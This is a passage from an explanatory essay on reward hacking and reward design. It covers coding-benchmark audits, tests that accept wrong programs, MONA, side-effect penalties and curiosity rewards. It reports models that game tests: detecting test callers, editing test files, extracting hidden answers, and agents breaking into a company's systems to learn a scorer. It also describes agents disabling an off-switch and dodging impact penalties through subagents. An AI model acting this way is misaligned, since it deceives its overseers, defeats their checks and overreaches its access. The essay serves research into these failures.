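A later model, GPT-5.2, nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Developers who used such a test as a training reward would be rewarding the model for remembering the original fix.

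OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of these accept incomplete fixes rather than reject correct ones. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers chose most often was tests that check too little.

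These audits show that tests written to check one developer's fix often define the task badly, even after experts have reviewed them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that tasks of this type have become a major source of training data for coding models, and that automated pipelines can produce their tests in large numbers. Similar faults are therefore likely in training, but the audits examined benchmarks, so they don't measure how often a training reward is wrong.

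### Tests that accept wrong programs

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong acceptances in both benchmarks and training data. For the benchmarks, a language model tried to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the developers' fix. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, 22.4% of the tasks had a passing patch that behaved differently from the fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. One patch changed its behaviour only when it detected that either of two particular test functions was calling it.

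A patch can behave differently without being wrong, since there is often more than one reasonable way to handle an unusual input. If only inputs described in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker was also told to cheat, so these figures show what the tests would allow, and an ordinary model in training might not cheat.

Rajan checked coding agents' attempts that the developers of an open model had kept for fine-tuning because the attempts passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 attempts that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different result from it on cases described in the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the differences and judged 60 of the attempts, or 6.9%, to be wrong fixes. Other model reviews gave rates between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. One of the fixes judged wrong removed security checks from a login service. Another detected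 the random seeds used by the tests and returned prepared answers from a table.

Agents can also interfere with the check. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that before the developers of one training pipeline added defences, agents read the project's version history, which can contain the fix, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. In 2.5% of cases, through no fault of the agent, the grader applied the reference fix before running the tests, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work. The developers then hid the history while the agent worked, withheld the tests until grading and blocked downloads.

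In the best-controlled experiment, rewarding wrong programs had almost no effect on the model's performance. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a small language model with GRPO on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy had to pass the original tests, about three per task, and the other had to pass about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang published the main analysis plan in advance and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

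The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, scored with the larger test sets, the copy trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the copy trained on the original tests, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points. Both copies improved over the starting model. About 48% of the 2,821 wrongly accepted programs contained real bugs, but the model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and their share didn't grow during training. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

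Part of the explanation may be that a test can make many mistakes and still favour correct work on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures this with

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of correct programs that the check accepts and FPR is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. If a check accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, a correct program earns 0.6 more on average. At $J = 0$, the reward no longer favours correct programs at all. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors found the change in behaviour that the theory predicts at this point.

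But $J$ is an average over the whole training set, so it can be high even when the tests accept some wrong programs. Real tests accept the same wrong program every time, so, as Zhang points out, more training doesn't average the error out. In the example above, the program that returns the last number earns 1 on every attempt.

There is also evidence that learning to exploit tests can affect a model's behaviour outside programming. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published an Anthropic study of reward hacking in production coding environments. Rajan and Zhang both cite its finding that models which learn to hack their rewards can also act against their developers' intentions in other ways. Zhang doesn't treat its own mild results as evidence against this finding, because the wrong programs in its experiment read like honest mistakes, whereas the Anthropic study concerned models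 that had learned to cheat.

### Measuring a model that cheats

If a model cheats during an evaluation, its score depends on what the evaluators decide to do about it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate changed enormously depending on how METR treated cheating:

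| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup, though it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

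These figures come from an evaluation and don't show what OpenAI rewarded in training. But a training reward that depended only on passing the tests would treat the cheating attempts the way the table's last row does. In August 2026, METR reported on another incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems during a security evaluation, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

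### Would better tests be enough?

Writing better tests helps. Rajan produced tests that caught 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the coding agent's training data while still accepting the reference fix. But 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote for the benchmark tasks rejected the reference fix, so using them unchecked would have replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacker could still exploit 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

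How good would the tests have to be before a designer could stop worrying? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal answer. They compare the true reward $R_1$ with a proxy $R_2$, the reward that the agent receives in training. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

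$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, the agent could switch from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ and earn more reward while doing worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the robot makes a fixed choice of which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. It can miss improvements, but it never gives a worse result a higher reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

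Allowing the agent to act at random makes the requirement much stricter. Take three programs for the largest-number task:

| Program returns | Correct ($R_1$) | Passes the tests ($R_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| The largest number | 1 | 1 |
| The last number | 0 | 1 |
| The first number | 0 | 0 |

If a model always writes the same program, the tests are unhackable. The correct program and the one that returns the last number earn the same reward, but no wrong program earns more than a correct one. Language models usually sample their answers at random, though, and then a single wrong program that passes is enough to make the tests hackable. Suppose a model writes the correct program half the time and the one that returns the first number the other half. It is right 50% of the time and earns 0.5 on average. If it switches to always writing the program that returns the last number, its reward rises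 to 1, but it is never right.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the agent may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action. Slight changes to the probabilities can turn any difference between the two rankings into a reversal. Considering only policies close to the best under the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

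The paper also claims that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists if the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding a condition. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it visits each state and action, the points must not all lie on one line. If they do, any proxy that distinguishes between the policies ranks them either in the true order or in exactly the reverse order.

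The theorem rules out a guarantee, but training can still go well. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward may never be hacked. In Zhang's experiment, the model improved even though the original tests were hackable.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training could make the model worse. The answer can still be unclear, as with the three programs, because always returning the largest number and always returning the last number both earn the maximum reward.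 The outcome then depends on which program training happens to produce.

A developer can't tell from the reward alone whether the model is producing more correct answers or more wrong answers that pass the tests. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when reward rises while correctness falls, and show that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that pass. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training updates. This makes those errors less likely and correct answers more likely, as long as the correction is stronger than the effect of the faulty reward. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only part of the answers was enough.

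### Rewarding steps instead of results

A designer can reward intermediate steps instead of improving the final check. For a maths problem, a process reward model, usually a language model trained as a judge, scores each reasoning step. This can catch faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and it can distinguish useful steps from pointless ones, which GRPO with a single final score can't do.

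But if training still maximises the sum of the step rewards, the agent can use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *MONA* with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote ten tests for a programming task, then wrote a program. Its reward for the tests depended on whether another language model judged them valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. Its reward for the program depended on how many of those tests the program passed.

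Suppose a model earns a reward of 0.9 for writing either easy or thorough tests, and the program then earns 1.0 on the easy tests but 0.5 on the thorough ones. The totals are 1.9 and 1.4, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests, even though the reward for writing them is no higher.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later reward from the first decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise the expected return, which includes the rewards for later steps. MONA maximises only

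$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, where the overseer may be a person or another model. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. It replaces the value that an ordinary agent learns from later rewards. In the example, easy and thorough tests now tie at 0.9, so the model has no reason to prefer the easy ones. An overseer who noticed the difference could give the thorough tests a higher score.

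Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using identical rewards for each step. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and programs that passed them without solving the task. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. It did better on those tests when trained with MONA, though it earned less reward. The setup was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

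In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

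The approval must not depend on what happens next. When the researchers based it on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten application, the model again learned to pass along the applicant's nationality. The overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a step looks sensible, which brings back the human judgement that verifiable rewards were supposed to replace.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have read the tests and written a program that returned each expected output. Designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and a single step can still fool the overseer.

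MONA's main drawback is lower performance, because the agent won't learn a good strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant.

For this reason, they advised developers in January 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the time, but to monitor for reward hacking and fix it when they found it. GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, which looks like the kind of multi-step hack MONA is designed to discourage. MONA would work here only if the overseer gave those submissions no approval.

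## Side effects: a penalty computed from the agent's own value estimates

A coding agent can delete an important file while writing a program that passes every test. If no test checks for the file, the agent earns the same reward as one that left it alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents make changes the user hadn't authorised in simulated office software. Across 201 tasks and 11 leading language models, this happened in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A reward based only on the outcome would count the runs in that second group as complete successes.

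Any outcome-based reward has this gap, because it covers only what its author thought to include. She could add a penalty for each kind of damage, as the driving rewards did for collisions, but she would never finish the list. She can't forbid all irreversible changes either, because some tasks require them. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), for example, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. The same agent shouldn't walk through a vase just because it stands on the shortest path across the room. A general penalty for side effects has to outweigh the few steps saved by breaking the vase but still leave the omelette worth making.

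### Measuring damage by lost opportunities

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a penalty that doesn't require the designer to name the vase. The designer gives the agent auxiliary goals in addition to its task, each with its own reward function. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it learns how well it could achieve them. For auxiliary goal $i$, it keeps estimates $Q_i(s,a)$ like those in Q-learning, which assume that it will pursue that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

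Attainable utility preservation (AUP) subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes these estimates, compared with doing nothing. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the new reward as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, $N$ is the number of auxiliary goals and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The 2019 paper divides the sum by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ instead of $N$, so that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten doesn't increase the penalty.

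Suppose that the route through the vase has a return of 0.9 and a detour has a return of 0.81. There is one auxiliary goal, and breaking the vase lowers the agent's value estimate for it from 0.8 to 0.2. The detour leaves the estimate alone. If the agent pays the penalty once, without discounting, the route through the vase is worth $0.9 - 0.6\lambda$. The agent takes the detour when

$$0.9 - 0.6\lambda < 0.81, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > 0.15$$

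With the 2019 scaling, the penalty is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the threshold for $\lambda$ falls to 0.12. The threshold also depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. If the designer adds three goals unrelated to the vase, the average change in the first formula drops to 0.15 and $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.6.

Turner and colleagues claim in their 2019 paper that random goals often work, so the designer may not need to think of the vase when choosing a goal. A random goal gives every state an arbitrary reward, probably including high rewards for some states in which the vase is intact. Breaking the vase puts those states permanently out of reach, so the best return the agent could get on that goal falls. Turner and colleagues expect the same to be true of the goal the designer intended, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals should usually preserve its ability to pursue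 hers. She can then correct the reward later, which would be futile if the agent had already wrecked the factory.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) later gave this idea a formal basis. It shows that an agent that learns the true objective after starting with an imperfect reward does best by trading off that reward against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks.

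### What to compare the world with

Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, measured damage in a related way, by the states that the agent can no longer reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\text{Reach}(x, y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{n}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability compares the present state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, which represents how things would have been otherwise, and averages the losses over all states:

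$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\left(\text{Reach}(s'_t, s) - \text{Reach}(s_t, s),\ 0\right)$$

For example, a room with four squares and two vases, each intact or broken, has 16 states. If travel time doesn't matter, breaking one vase makes eight of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both raises it to 0.75. A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state would be 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would receive no further penalty for breaking the other.

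The baseline state affects the agent's behaviour at least as much as the formula does. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds, scoring desired behaviour as 1 and undesired behaviour as 0.

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. In one environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, and the agent is penalized even though it didn't cause the change. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP's measure took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, while an agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8.

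Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer then eats the sushi either way, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in a second environment, the agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Agents with this type of penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

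Stepwise inaction avoids both problems by using as its baseline what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent receives one penalty, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by moving it back. AUP uses this baseline, so its formula compares $Q_i(s,a)$ with $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$.

Stepwise inaction has trouble with delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing for several steps from both the current state and the baseline state, then compare the results. Doing nothing may still be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The crash would also spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling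 it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would then have to define a baseline for each task.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and other researchers later proposed rewarding the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, in a way that gives it no reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause. They left open how to extend this to worlds with random events.

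### Five grid worlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one side effect that the reward ignored. Agents earned 1 for completing the task, and the researchers subtracted 2, without the agent seeing it, if the agent caused the side effect. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions. One version of AUP learned everything by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. Another used the same learned value estimates but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

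| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | AUP, no planning | AUP, planning | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the agent's off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
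| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

In the crate world, five random goals were enough to protect the crate. If most goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number before one happened to protect it.

The off-switch case shows why AUP penalises gains in the estimates as well as losses. An agent that is about to be switched off can pursue no goal afterwards, so disabling the switch raises all its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing. A penalty for losses alone does not discourage this, and both relative reachability and a version of AUP that penalised only losses failed the test.

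AUP without planning failed for a different reason. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the estimate assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step and disable the switch then. The penalty is therefore 1, although the true difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. The planning version simulated doing nothing for longer, so its simulation included the shutdown.

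Relative reachability did worse than AUP in these tests mainly because it used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five with their choices of baseline and of which changes to penalise. It is also less practical than AUP because it requires the reachability between every pair of states, while AUP requires one set of value estimates for each auxiliary goal.

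### SafeLife

The grid worlds had a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test and noted that both methods needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the green cells, which form patterns that the agent can easily destroy. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

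In an environment with billions of states, purely random goals would take too long to learn. In their 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress its observations into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward, without choosing what it represented. The agent spent a million steps learning to estimate the value of this reward and 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, while $\lambda$ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

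The comparison was with an agent that the researchers trained by PPO on the task reward alone. Agents trained for five million steps, or six million on the task with more green cells:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
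| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

It is odd that a penalty would raise the task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty acts as reward shaping and speeds up learning, but they don't know why it would, since shaping usually requires some knowledge of the task.

Penalising every difference between the present grid and the starting one caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the three tasks where the green cells stayed still by themselves. This is as one would expect, because on those tasks the penalty was close to the side-effect score itself. But agents trained with this penalty earned less reward, and they usually earned none when yellow cells appeared at random. AUP gives only a small penalty for changes that the agent can easily reverse, such as moving a crate.

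When the auxiliary reward was a random combination of pixels, without the trained network, AUP cut side effects by 48% on the task with yellow cells but only slightly on the others. In a separate series of runs on the first task, AUP with the standard settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The main comparison also tested agents in the environments they had trained in. More auxiliary goals had helped in the grid worlds, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one.

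### How far the penalty can be trusted

Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain that last result, but their data suggest that the agent had trouble learning the more complicated auxiliary goals. If an agent hasn't learned that a vase matters to any of its goals, it receives no penalty for breaking the vase. Two agents can therefore do the same damage and receive different penalties. Turner and colleagues add that an agent's estimates may miss distant effects, and that some environments have no action equivalent to doing nothing.

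The penalty also discourages useful change. In the 2019 grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and so reduced every auxiliary value to zero. With the scaling used there, the penalty for finishing was $\lambda$. The reward for reaching the goal was 1, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving when $\lambda$ was too high. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that early mistakes come from too much caution. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes choosing the weight as a separate practical difficulty from choosing a baseline and a measure of deviation.

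*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also objects that AUP preserves the agent's own options rather than those of the people it affects. A household robot that locks its owner out and keeps the key can still do everything it could do before, so it might receive almost no penalty. The paper instead lets the agent pursue its objective only within a constraint based on harm to the person affected.

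Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, found what may be the most serious problem. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a 2020 post, he imagines a robot that earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Squares in alcoves along the corridor permanently give a robot the power to teleport. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which the robot can only do by teleporting, so its value estimate depends on its distance from the nearest alcove. It starts two moves from an alcove. If $\lambda$ is large, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying exactly two moves from the nearest alcove, as the designer intended.

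Now suppose there are spare parts nearby. The robot can build a second robot without changing its own distance from the alcoves, so it incurs no penalty. From then on it does nothing, which by definition has no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The second robot walks into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and earns the reward for the first robot.

Armstrong's longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows that simulating several steps ahead doesn't generally solve this. The second robot can limit its behavior only in the situations that the penalty simulates and act freely in all others. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, a second robot is somewhat constrained but can still gain more power than the penalty was meant to allow. The agent can also lower the penalty without building anything. The penalty measures what the agent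 could do next, so the agent can reduce it by limiting its own future actions. For example, a robot that disabled its ability to turn could walk straight past the red button without becoming more able to press it.

In a comment on the first post, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge for penalties of this kind. He thought it should be possible to define an agent's own power in a way that closes the gap. The experiments don't test this, because none of the agents in them could build another agent. A language-model agent with permission to start other agents could create one without spare parts.

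### Side-effect penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models. They object that the original needs value estimates for every auxiliary goal and gives the designer no principled way to choose $\lambda$. Their method replaces the value estimates with scores $q_i(s,a)$ from several smaller models that act as overseers. It applies the penalty when the agent chooses an action instead of during training. The agent takes the action with the highest

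$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where $U$ is the agent's own rating of the action and $a_0$ is a cautious alternative. After each step, the method adjusts the weight according to the harm $\ell_t$ that the action caused and a target rate $\alpha$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\left(\ell_t - \alpha\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, one violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel one violation, so the weight has no net change when 10% of steps are violations.

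They tested the method on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks harm, deception and other ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. The averages over ten games of 100 steps were:

| Method | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
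| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent with a 15% target did about as well as the one with no penalty, given that the reward varied by about 7 to 13 points between games. Stricter targets lowered the reward more. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed the target if the cautious action is always safe and every other action gets a different score from at least one overseer. They warn that limiting the long-run rate gives little protection against a rare catastrophe.

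The method loses part of AUP's appeal because the designer must again specify what counts as harm. Adjusting the weight requires recognising violations after they happen, and in these games another set of calls to Claude Sonnet did this using the benchmark's list of violations. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise subtracts a weighted harm rate, measured against a reference action, from the outcome. That suits decisions such as whether to operate on a patient, where there is an obvious alternative treatment and doctors know which complications to count.

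A penalty for a specific harm can still reduce useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for harming that team reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps. But the rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who asked for help fell by the same amount. The paper also tested automatic reports of the errors that an edit had caused elsewhere, and its results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep doing favours while choosing safer ways to do them.

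Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and restrict what the agent can do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes software that gives each action only the permissions it needs, and other software that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's developer label it as read-only or destructive, but treats these labels only as hints.

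## Surprise: rewards computed from prediction errors

AUP uses the agent's value estimates to discourage it from changing things, whereas designers mostly use prediction errors to encourage an agent to try something new. This helps when the outcome they care about is rare. An agent that moves at random will soon reach a goal at the end of a three-cell corridor, but it might never reach one at the end of a thousand-cell corridor, and until it earns a reward it has nothing to learn from.

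An agent can mispredict what it will observe next or how much reward it will get. Researchers usually use "curiosity reward" for a bonus based on errors in predicting observations. Errors in predicting reward are TD errors, and Gershman proposes an agent that maximises them.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a curious agent in 1991. It contains a model that predicts the next observation from the present one and the action, and it receives a reward when the prediction is wrong. If $\hat o_{t+1}$ is the predicted observation and $o_{t+1}$ the actual one, a simple version is

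$$r^{\text{int}}_{t+1} = \left\|\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

As the model learns, its errors shrink and familiar parts of the world stop paying. Schmidhuber called this boredom.

Designers usually multiply the bonus by a weight $\beta$ and add it to the task reward. Juechems and Summerfield note in *Where does value come from?* that such signals often speed up learning, but that in most research they only supplement an external reward, which someone still has to write.

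Predicting observations becomes difficult when the agent sees through a camera. Most of the pixels may have nothing to do with what it is doing, such as those that show leaves moving in the wind. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues had the agent predict a compressed description of the image, $\phi(s)$. To learn this description, they trained a network to guess the agent's action from the images before and after it. The leaves don't help with that guess, so the description tends to leave them out. The bonus is the error in predicting the next description:

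$$r^{\text{int}}_{t+1} = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus.

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2018, doesn't predict the future at all. It uses a network $f$ with random weights that never change, and trains a second network $\hat f$ to copy its output on the screens the agent visits:

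$$r^{\text{int}}_{t+1} = \left\|\hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

The copy is accurate on screens like those the agent has often seen and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so the agent gets more reward for reaching new places.

Random network distillation became well known for its results on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb ladders, cross a rope and avoid a rolling skull before scoring any points. DeepMind's DQN agent, which explored by taking occasional random actions, scored 0 in 2015. The random network distillation agent, which received the game's points as well as the bonus, averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising places before exploring further, later averaged more than 43,000.

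Curiosity rewards fail when something stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it. Suppose cell A of the corridor contains a machine that tosses a fair coin, showing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays there forever earns $0.25\beta/(1-0.9) = 2.5\beta$. Walking to the goal earns 0.81, so for any $\beta$ above about 0.32 the best policy is to stay.

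Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. In another 2018 study, Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually found the goal. Pathak's compressed description doesn't help, because the agent's own action changes the picture. Random network distillation works better if there are only a few channels, since the second network can learn every picture.

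Another drawback, which Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) point out in *The pursuit of happiness*, is that a curious agent can spend too long learning to control parts of its environment that don't matter, when it could have used the few rewards it has already found to decide where to look.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

One remedy for the noisy television is to reward a fall in the error. Schmidhuber suggested this in the 1990s, and Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner built a robot system around the idea in 2007. If $\bar e$ is the average prediction error over a stretch of time, the reward for learning progress is

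$$r^{\text{LP}} = \bar e_{\text{earlier}} - \bar e_{\text{recent}}$$

With some made-up errors, the two kinds of reward compare as follows:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Opening a familiar door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulling a lever it is starting to understand | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

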